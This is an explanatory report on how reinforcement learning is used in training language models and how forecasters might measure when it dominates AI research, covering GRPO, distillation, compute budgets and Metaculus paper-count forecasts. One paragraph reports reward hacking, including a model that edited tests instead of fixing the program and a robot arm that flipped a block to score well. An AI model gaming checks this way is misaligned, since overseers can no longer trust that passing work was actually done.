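# Forecasting when reinforcement learning will dominate AI research, and how to measure it

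## What reinforcement learning is and where it enters the making of an AI model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its actions and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers developed RL over several decades, mostly on games and control problems. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, adopted it late, and for some years they used it only to refine models that had already learned almost everything they knew from text. By late 2026, some developers were using more computing time for RL than for training on text. Forecasters now ask when RL will become the dominant way of making AI, or whether it already has. That question is hard to state without some idea of what happens in a single step of RL and where RL fits into a model's training.

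### Learning from a score

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, which is the *state*, and switches the heater on or off, which is the *action*. The room is the *environment*, which warms or cools and so produces the next reading. The *reward* is a number that is higher when the room is near 70. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the reading. It starts out random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, the policy settles on turning the heater on below 70 and off otherwise, even though the designer supplied only the reward and no rule or examples of correct switching.

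In a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. Many programs simplify further by treating the whole response as a single action with a single reward at the end. There is then barely an environment, since the model answers a prompt from a list, a scorer marks the answer, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. An agent that runs commands on a computer is closer to the thermostat, because each command changes what it sees next.

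When a model learns to predict text, the data contain the right answer at every position. The model predicts each next token of a passage, and the algorithm raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In RL the dataset provides only prompts, as SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, points out, and the training system has to generate the signal itself. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts the earlier stages, which fit the model to fixed targets, with RL, which maximises E[R(x)], the average reward R over outputs x that the model itself produces.

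The reward gives the model little information. A solution of several thousand tokens may earn a single 1, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it. But the model can go beyond what people have written down. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this as a reason for relying on RL in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), where it argued that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples.

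### From raw text to a finished model

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model family released with its training data, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but not yet fitted to any particular job.

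*Mid-training* continues next-token training on a smaller, better selection of text. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens for it, then another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the text the model can handle at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical size at 100 to 500 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, science and code, and says the purpose is to prepare the model for RL. The model picks up habits such as checking a step, backtracking or splitting a problem into parts, which RL can later strengthen. The guide cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains on Alibaba's Qwen models, which had plenty of reasoning text in their mid-training, and failed entirely on Meta's Llama, which lacked it. Some of what RL appears to achieve is therefore the result of earlier training.

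*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. The resulting model responds in the right form, answering a question where a base model might simply continue the text. SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data, but they have grown. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples in 2022, and the open model Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, most of them written by other models.

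*RL* needs prompts or tasks, an environment to attempt them in, and a grader to score the attempts. It keeps the same network but shifts its probabilities toward whatever scored well. The shift can be large. When DeepSeek-AI ran RL directly on a base model, without SFT, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

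The output of that model, R1-Zero, was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained its successor, R1, with SFT, then RL, then SFT and RL again. The second round of SFT drew on the best outputs of the first round of RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, finds the same basic sequence in the Qwen3 reports and treats the repetition as one pipeline run twice. SFT and RL together make up *post-training*.

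Data size is a poor guide to how much compute these stages use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in all of Olmo 3's post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. But in RL, a one-line prompt can require 16 rollouts of many thousands of tokens each, and the model has to generate all of them before it learns from any. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per rollout at first and 65,536 later.

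### One step, with four rollouts

DeepSeek's runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the score an unfinished answer will get. GRPO drops this second model and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

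One prompt in Lambert's book asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Suppose the model writes four rollouts, and a short program scores each one 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 58 (leaves out 19) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
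| 4 | 77 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group.

Then comes the update. For every token in every rollout, the algorithm works out the direction in which to move the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that this token becomes more likely in this place. It multiplies that direction by the advantage and adds up the results:

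change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(token | prompt and text so far)

Here π is the probability the model gives the token, and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. Rollouts 1 and 4 make their tokens more likely, and rollouts 2 and 3 make theirs less likely. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the correct additions early in rollout 2 become less likely along with the mistake at the end. This effect tends to cancel out over many rollouts, because the same correct additions also appear in the successful attempts.

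Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value when the model wrote the rollout, and a penalty can discourage drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty has weakened over time. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and many later reasoning runs leave it out.

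If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Training therefore needs prompts that the model gets right only some of the time, and those prompts change as the model improves. With one success in four, the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. Some researchers consider this weighting a distortion, because dividing by a small standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right. Lambert describes a version that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

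### Where the reward comes from

*RL from human feedback* (RLHF) is used for tasks where a program can't check the answer as it could check a sum, such as writing a clear explanation of opportunity cost. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, and RL uses that prediction as the reward. In practice, people may do little of the judging. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another of the company's language models had judged.

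*RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. For mathematics problems, the check compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs the model's code against unit tests and typically gives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Lambert, who was in the group that coined the term in 2024, recalls that they first planned to call it RL with ground truth rewards. That name didn't fit well, because a test can confirm that a program works even when many different programs would be correct.

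In a middle approach, a language model grades answers against a written rubric. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected this approach to extend RL to fields such as writing and strategy, which have no answer key.

### From games to agents

RL became well known through systems that mastered Go and chess and through OpenAI Five, which used PPO to master the video game Dota 2. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake on which RL was only the cherry. The first RLHF models were consistent with this view. InstructGPT, in March 2022, finished training with a modest RL stage on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, showed that large-scale RLVR could train a model to reason at length before answering, and the rest of the industry soon followed. In 2026 the emphasis moved to agents. *Pushing Frontiers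 in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows rollout times from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, where the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics and science. Several developers now use RL to train separate specialist models and then merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on text the student writes. By December 2026 Lambert judged, in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), that RL on balance used more compute than pretraining.

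A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is usually measured in FLOPs. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whether or not it is fully busy. Chips in RL spend much of their time sampling text, which doesn't keep them fully busy, so RL's share of GPU-hours is larger than its share of FLOPs.

### Why anyone forecasts RL's share

One reason is that a company expecting to spend most of its training budget on RL will want a different mix of hardware from one expecting to spend it on pretraining. Much of the work in RL is inference, which means running a model to produce text, and Patel and AJ add that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips.

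RL's share also affects what models become good at. OpenAI's o1 improved most in subjects where answers can be checked. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major capability gains of late 2025 to growing RL compute. Outsiders can't easily test that claim, because developers were also improving pretraining during those months. If the claim is right, abilities should continue to grow fastest wherever someone can build a good grader.

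RL also creates a safety problem called *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole in the reward or the environment to score well without doing the intended task. Patel and AJ give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly edited tests instead of fixing the program. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last RL stage. A model trained only to predict text may repeat falsehoods or prejudices from its data, but its training has no grader to exploit. How large RL becomes will partly determine how AI safety work should be divided between training text and RL's graders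 and environments.

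## Deciding what counts as reinforcement learning and what counts as dominance

Before counting papers, GPU-hours or dollars, forecasters have to decide which methods count as RL and what RL would have to do to dominate. For example, if a developer reports using 40% of its training compute for RL, that figure may or may not include training one model to copy another model's probabilities. And although 40% is less than half, RL may still be the largest single use of the developer's training compute.

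### Where to draw the line

Training a model with GRPO on the sum-of-primes question is RL by any definition. Many other methods use a reward at some step, or learn from a model trained with RL, and fit the usual definition only partly.

A narrow definition also requires that the reward measure how good each attempt was and that the updated model make the next attempts. A broad definition includes any post-training on rewards, preferences, or the outputs of an RL-trained model. The narrow definition is the better default because it is closer to what developers usually call RL and avoids counting the same RL twice, once when it trains a teacher model and again when a student model copies the teacher.

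Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a long-standing dispute. It starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one not (y⁻), and minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability a frozen reference copy assigns to it, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the reference and the other answer less likely. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same objective as RLHF without a reward model or RL optimizer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) classes it as an offline, supervised procedure that keeps an implicit reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a section on DPO, which describes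 it as removing the need for RL.

DPO falls outside the narrow definition because the model in training never has to act. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, DPO doesn't depend on how the answers were generated, so another model can have written all of them. Under this definition, a developer that replaces PPO with DPO lowers its RL share even though its goal is the same. This probably affects counts of papers more than counts of compute, because DPO has led to a large academic literature but needs no rollouts during training.

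### Fine-tuning on selected answers

In *rejection sampling*, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader picks the best, and SFT trains the model on those. Lambert calls it a "hard-to-place tool", because developers use it before RL, after RL or instead of it.

Take the four answers to the sum-of-primes question again, of which the first and fourth were right. Rejection sampling keeps those two and discards the others. GRPO also learns from the wrong answers by making them less likely, and that looks like a clean difference between SFT and RL. It isn't one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, build on an RL method called MaxRL, which ignores wrong answers and weights each right one by 1/p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of answers that were right. With two right out of four, each right answer gets a weight of 2. Writing g for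 the direction that makes an answer more likely, the average update is

(2g₁ + 0 + 0 + 2g₄) / 4 = (g₁ + g₄) / 2

The right-hand side is also the update that SFT would make on a dataset containing only answers 1 and 4, so RL and SFT are the same calculation for this one step. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case of RL in which every reward is 1 and the data never change. *PriFT* (2026) cites a paper by Qin and Springenberg whose title includes the claim that SFT on curated data "is reinforcement learning".

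After an update, MaxRL soon has the updated model write a new batch of answers, while rejection sampling keeps training on the old batch. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that a model learning only from successes stays close to the model that generated them, so it eventually stops improving until new answers are sampled. Rejection sampling is best counted as SFT when it is done once or in a few separate rounds, and as RL when answers are continually resampled.

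*CUA-Master* (2026), on agents that operate computers, clearly counts as SFT. Its developers repeatedly fine-tune on verified attempts, but they restart each iteration from the same base checkpoint and use the term RL only for a later stage in live environments. Meta's Llama 3 is closer to the line between SFT and RL. It went through six rounds of sampling, filtering, SFT and DPO, and the best models from one round seeded the next. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, list it as having no online RL. Any cut-off in the number of rounds would be arbitrary, so forecasters do better to accept the developer's own label in such cases.

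Some developers run SFT on traces from a *different* model that was trained with RL. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 trained three specialists by RL, fine-tuned one model on their traces, and then ran RL again. The argument for counting the fine-tuning step as RL is that the skill in the traces came from RL. But the specialists' training is already counted as RL, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, classes fitting action labels as supervised learning even if the policy itself collected them. Counting the step would also turn most of an ordinary SFT stage into RL. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes millions of SFT examples with answers written by the company's own specialist models. Not counting the step does leave a gap when the teacher model belongs to another company, because the teacher's RL then appears nowhere in the student's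 accounts.

### On-policy distillation

No other boundary case moves as much compute. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a rollout and a teacher model works out what probability it would have given each token. The student then learns from the gap:

advantage of a token = log( π_teacher / π_student )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the advantage is about +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gave it 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO spreads one score over thousands of tokens.

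Xiaomi's report introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) in January 2026. The developer trains specialists separately, mostly by RL, and then distils them into one student, sending each prompt to the teacher for its subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used more than ten teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same pattern in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for its spread: RL on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, separate teams can build specialists in parallel, and on-policy distillation had matured. However, they found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5, and MAI-Thinking-1 combined its specialists by SFT instead.

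Developers disagree on whether to call this stage RL. Xiaomi describes it as an on-policy RL objective, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists it as the second of two RL stages. DeepSeek says distillation "entirely replaced" its mixed RL stage, and Solar Open 2's developers compare theirs to interactive imitation learning. The labels partly reflect how developers implement the stage. Xiaomi and Instella-MoE's developers take the gap between the two models' probabilities for each sampled token and use it as the advantage in an RL update. DeepSeek and Solar Open 2's developers compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This no longer looks like an RL update, and DeepSeek found it more stable. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* treats the method as separate from both SFT and RL, but implements it with a one-line change to an RL program.

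In on-policy distillation, the student's actions are scored by how closely they resemble the teacher's. Thinking Machines gives the example of a student that treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. A reward for solving the task would have penalised that answer. Pure on-policy distillation therefore falls outside the narrow definition, but the RL that trained the teachers still counts.

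Not everything the student receives comes from RL, either. In Xiaomi's results on twelve benchmarks, the best available teacher was an RL specialist on six, an SFT model on one and the student itself on five. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi trained some teachers by SFT because it could not design a reliable reward for the open-ended tasks they covered.

A run that mixes RL with distillation counts as RL in full if a task reward shapes the update and the same rollouts serve both purposes. One example is the RL run for a coding agent described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, in which a rollout may contain hundreds of tool calls. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. It then uses the model's probabilities with the hint as the teacher for the same model without it, on that turn only. The ordinary reward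 still applies to the whole rollout. Xiaomi's run also qualifies because, by default, it adds an outcome-based advantage, multiplied by a constant α, to its distillation advantage. The rule's weakness is that even a very small α would make an entire distillation stage count as RL.

These decisions about what counts as RL can change a developer's RL share even if its ambitions stay the same. DeepSeek combined the specialist models behind V3.2 using SFT and then a mixed RL run, but it used distillation for V4. Distillation can also take much less compute. Thinking Machines cites a Qwen3 comparison in which RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6% on the AIME mathematics test, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

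### Rollouts, graders and preparation for RL

Rollouts generated for RL count as RL, including those the algorithm later discards. Generating them changes no weights, so one could call it inference and count only the updates as training, but that would leave out much of the computing that RL requires. Lambert also includes rollouts when he compares RL with pretraining. Rollouts generated for distillation or rejection sampling count toward those stages instead. Separating them takes some bookkeeping, since DeepSeek, for example, runs one generation service for both RL and distillation.

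Grader compute should also count as RL, since there is no reward without it. Separating the two would be nearly impossible for DeepSeek-V4, because on tasks without a simple check the model grades its own rollouts against a rubric, and RL trains its grading along with its answering. The argument for leaving graders out is stronger when the grader is a set of unit tests. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 containers at once to train its coding agent, and such work usually runs on ordinary processors, so it adds to the cost in dollars but not to a count of AI-chip hours.

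Mid-training doesn't count as RL, even when its purpose is to prepare a model for RL. Lambert regards the reasoning traces in mid-training as crucial to scaling RL well, and the OctoThinker comparison of Qwen and Llama supports this view. But the model is still predicting text it is given, and outsiders can't observe why a lab did the mid-training. If preparing a model for RL were enough, pretraining would count too.

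### When the stages run together

All these rulings assume that training comes in stages. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tests how early RL can begin. The study pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, then separately trained each saved checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. At the checkpoint from 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone beat SFT alone on first-attempt accuracy and matched SFT followed by RL.

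The early result is fragile. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds improved a great deal and others not at all, and the GSM8K figures for that period come from the best of four seeds. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL added 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT. Telling what counts as RL is still easy here, because each RL run branches off from a saved checkpoint. It is harder with methods that apply an RL objective to the pretraining text itself. Those count as RL if the model makes attempts and learns from their scores, regardless of when in training this happens or where the text comes from.

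Song and colleagues go further and remove the separate training stages. MaxRL's update has the same form as the update for text prediction, so they put web text, worked solutions and the model's own successful answers into one buffer and train on all of them with one loss. Conventional training is then the special case in which the mixture switches abruptly from one source to the next.

The experiment compared staged and unified training on a model with 124 million parameters. Staged training used 20 billion tokens of pretraining text, then 510 million tokens of mid-training data with solved reasoning puzzles, then RL on new puzzles. Unified training mixed the solved puzzles into the last part of pretraining and kept them in the mixture during RL. With the same number of RL updates, the best unified mixtures beat the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training.

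The result is less one-sided when total compute is held equal. On puzzles of the sizes used in RL training, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest compute budgets, while staged training was more accurate in between. Staged training also tended to do better on coverage, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is right. On the larger, unseen puzzles, unified training led at almost every budget. In a second experiment, with 760 million parameters and real mid-training data, mixing hardly changed mathematics accuracy, reduced forgetting and lowered coding accuracy. After all the models went through the same RL on coding, the unified ones had higher accuracy. The models were very small, most runs had a single RL task, and the paper has no scaling law, so the work gives little reason to expect large developers to abandon staged training soon.

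The unified system suggests a more durable way to count RL compute, because it works whether or not anyone calls part of the run an RL stage. A generator produces the model's attempts, and a trainer draws a chosen fraction of its tokens from them. RL compute is then the compute used to generate and grade the attempts, plus the compute used to train on those tokens.

### Four meanings of dominance

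The strictest meaning of dominance is a *majority*, or more than half of a total. Both the total and its categories have to be explicit. In a SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces, "post-training and RL" makes up an estimated 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026, but that category could also include SFT and DPO, so RL alone could be under half.

A *plurality* requires only that RL be the largest category, so the answer can depend on how finely someone divides the categories. Lambert's lecture separates RLVR from preference training such as RLHF. Suppose pretraining takes 40% of a budget, RLVR 35%, RLHF 10% and everything else 15%. RL leads with 45% if RLVR and RLHF are counted together, but pretraining leads if they are counted separately.

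*Indispensability at the frontier* means that nobody builds a leading model without RL. Llama 3 was trained without online RL in 2024, but the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe all seem to use RL somewhere, even if only to train teacher models. By this standard RL may already dominate, but pretraining meets it too, since even R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, started from a pretrained model. A method can also be indispensable and still require few resources.

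RL could instead be the *main source of new gains*. Many people mean this when they say that RL drives progress, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires estimating how a model would have turned out without the extra RL. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, against 28.3 for the V3.2 base model, before either had any post-training. Xiaomi's student model rose from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by learning from an RL-trained specialist that scored 74.2. That improvement originated in the specialist's RL and reached the student through distillation, and there is no rule for dividing the credit between the two methods.

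The word "paradigm" is also ambiguous. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used it for the achievements that a scientific community shares and that teach its members which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Xiaomi's report calls MOPD a "new post-training paradigm", meaning little more than a new method. We can't infer a paradigm in Kuhn's sense from a share of papers. Most papers could be about RL while researchers still assumed that ability comes from predicting text and RL only brings it out. Or researchers could adopt Song and colleagues' view, in which case RL might use most of the compute within a framework of likelihood fitting. A forecaster who wants a definite answer should ask about a share, such as the share of papers. Which framework researchers hold in common is a separate question, perhaps one for a survey.

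### One budget, two answers

The budget below is for a hypothetical developer that trains specialist models with RL and distils them into a final model. The numbers are percentages of the developer's training compute. The *RL ratio* is RL compute divided by pretraining compute for the same model, and the *crossover* is the date when this ratio passes 1.

| Item | Share of budget | RL, narrow definition | RL, broad definition |
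|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-training | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on specialists: rollouts | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| RL on specialists: weight updates | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| RL on specialists: graders | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| On-policy distillation | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Rejection sampling and SFT on the results | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| SFT on the specialists' traces | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| DPO | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **55** |
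| RL ratio | | 0.81 | 1.49 |
| Past the crossover? | | No | Yes |
| Largest category? | | No, pretraining is | Yes |
| Majority? | | No | Yes |

Distillation accounts for most of the difference. Adding it to the narrow total gives RL 43% of the budget and a ratio of 1.16, which is enough for the crossover and a plurality but not a majority.

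## Measuring by publications

Few developers publish a training budget as detailed as the one above, but researchers publish thousands of papers that anyone can count. Forecasters were already predicting the number of RL papers in 2020. The count depends heavily on how one decides that a paper is about RL. Even a good count measures what researchers write about, which may differ greatly from how companies use their chips.

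### Recognising an RL paper

The simplest method is a *keyword search*, which counts every paper whose title or abstract contains "reinforcement learning". Anyone can repeat it in a minute, but it misses some RL papers and counts others that it shouldn't. The abstract of *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, mentions policy optimization but not "reinforcement learning", so the search misses it. The search does count the original DPO paper, because its abstract uses the term to explain what DPO replaces, even though DPO falls outside the narrow definition. Searching the full text would find papers like *DeepSeekMath*, but also every paper that mentions RL in passing.

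A second option is to count papers by *arXiv category*. Most AI researchers post their papers on the website arXiv, often before peer review, and file each one under one or more subject categories. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) used these categories for a question on how many AI papers would appear from July to September 2020. It counted papers filed under artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. Forecasters gave a 56% chance to the range from 10,000 to 12,000, which proved correct. The method works for AI as a whole, but RL has no category of its own, and its papers are a minority within several. Category counts can therefore supply the total number of AI papers needed to calculate RL's share, but not the number of RL papers.

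Conferences also collect *author keywords*. Authors know their papers well, but they don't label them consistently. The *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists "Reinforcement Learning" and "reinforcement learning" as separate keywords, and a paper labelled only "RLVR" appears under neither. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also has authors choose a single *primary area* from a fixed list. This standardizes the labels, but a paper on using RL to make a language model reason has to go under either RL or language models.

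Software can choose the keywords instead. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used this approach on 80,814 papers accepted at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Its program picks the phrases closest in meaning to each document, then merges variants of the same term. In 2025, the label "reinforcement learning" alone covered about 595 papers. Adding related labels, such as deep, offline and multi-agent RL, raised the number to about 1,202.

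A *trained classifier* learns from papers that people have already sorted into RL and other topics, and then sorts the rest. It can recognise an RL paper that never uses the phrase. However, even a small error rate distorts the result when most papers are about something else. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 papers are about RL, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the RL papers and 95% of the others. It finds 570 of the 600, but it also wrongly adds 470 of the other 9,400. It therefore reports an RL share of 10.4% when the true share is 6%. Someone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

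true share = (10.4% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 6%

The error rates change as the vocabulary changes, though, and a classifier trained on papers from 2019 was not trained on the term GRPO. A general-purpose language model can label papers without such training. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one to write two or three topic labels for each of 13,388 papers. A paper can then count as both RL and language-model research, but the model produced so many different labels that the system had to merge them every month, and another model might merge them differently.

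### The Metaculus questions

In December 2020, Metaculus (2020), a site that combines many people's forecasts into one, asked how many RL papers would appear on arXiv between 14 December 2020 and 14 June 2021. The combined forecast of 60 people was 1,748, which was 10% higher than the actual number, 1,590.

A month later Metaculus (2021) asked the same question about the year from 14 January 2021. Its 37 forecasters expected 4,031 papers, 19% more than the 3,375 that appeared. They were also too confident, since the middle half of the probability Metaculus displayed ran from 3,805 to 4,269 and the result was 430 papers below that range. Doubling the six-month forecast would have given about 3,500, within 4% of the actual number, so the one-year forecasters seem to have expected a faster rise than occurred.

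Both questions belonged to a tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed it when 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Forecasters had overestimated the number of papers in various subfields of machine learning and underestimated progress on benchmarks. Prieto cautions that a six-month count may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth. This record is a weak reason to lower a forecast of RL papers. Most of these questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the surge of RL for language models came later.

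Two longer-term questions are still unresolved. One is how many RL papers will appear between 14 January 2021 and 1 January 2027. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on 13 March 2025, when the estimate was about 35,600, and is due to resolve the question on 31 December 2026. DeepSeek had released R1 less than two months before forecasting closed, so forecasters had little time to see how researchers would respond.

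A cumulative total is hard to judge by eye, but it is easy to convert into a growth rate. The six-year question starts on the same day as the one-year question, so its first year contributed 3,375 papers. If the annual number then grows at a constant rate g, the six years add up to

3,375 × [(1 + g)⁶ − 1] / g

This equals 35,600 when g is about 0.22. The annual count would then reach about 9,300 in 2026.

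The other question runs from 14 December 2020 to 1 January 2031, and its answer scale stops at 50,000. With ten years in the formula instead of six, growth of only 8.5% a year would reach the top of the scale. The table converts the other published forecasts in the same way, rounding the period down to ten years.

| Question | Forecast | Total papers | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2027 | Lower quartile, October 2024 | 26,430 | 11% |
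| To January 2027 | Median, October 2024 | 34,770 | 21% |
| To January 2027 | Last estimate, March 2025 | 35,600 | 22% |
| To January 2027 | Upper quartile, October 2024 | 46,180 | 33% |
| To January 2031 | Lower quartile, February 2025 | 38,470 | 3% |
| To January 2031 | Top of the scale | 50,000 | 8.5% |

The longer question is of little use because its scale stops at 50,000. Growth of 8.5% was a very low bar in 2020, since *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that machine-learning papers on arXiv had grown tenfold in the previous five years, or about 58% a year. When forecasting on the question closed in February 2025, Metaculus showed 54.5% of the probability above 50,000, with no way to tell whether people meant 51,000 or 150,000. The median of 49,800 that Metaculus had shown a few months earlier was probably mostly an effect of the ceiling. A similar question on few-shot learning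 (learning from a handful of examples) had the same problem, and Metaculus reported its last estimate only as more than 20,000.

If RL papers keep growing at 22% a year, their total will pass 50,000 in early 2028, almost three years before the question resolves. The forecasts below the ceiling are also hard to reconcile with the six-year question. If the annual number of papers grew by 11% a year up to 2026, as in the lower quartile of the six-year question, and then stopped growing, the ten-year total would still be about 49,000. Yet forecasters on the ten-year question put a quarter of their probability below 38,470. Some of those forecasts may have been old ones that nobody updated.

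Anyone comparing today's count with the 35,600 needs the exact search string from the resolution criteria (the written rules that decide the answer), because searching titles, abstracts or full texts would give very different totals. One way to check the search is to run it for the year starting 14 January 2021, which should return about 3,375 papers.

### More papers, but a similar share

Even if the number of RL papers reached 35,600, that wouldn't show that RL was becoming dominant. Du and colleagues report that arXiv now receives nearly 30,000 papers a month in all subjects, or about 360,000 a year. The 9,300 RL papers implied for 2026 would be about 2.6% of that total. RL's share of AI papers would be more informative, but the number of AI papers has also been growing quickly.

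Khanbayov and Kurban's data cover three general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML), plus ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision. The number of RL papers at these five conferences rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase. But the total number of papers rose from 2,445 to 19,800, so RL's share grew only from 5.6% to 6.1%. RL papers grew by 31% a year and all papers by 30%. At those rates, RL would need more than two centuries to reach half of all papers.

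Language models overtook RL as the largest topic during 2024 by the single-label count. In 2025, 3,720 papers, about 19% of the total, had a keyword containing "language model". RL therefore had neither a majority nor a plurality of papers at these conferences, even with its subtopics included.

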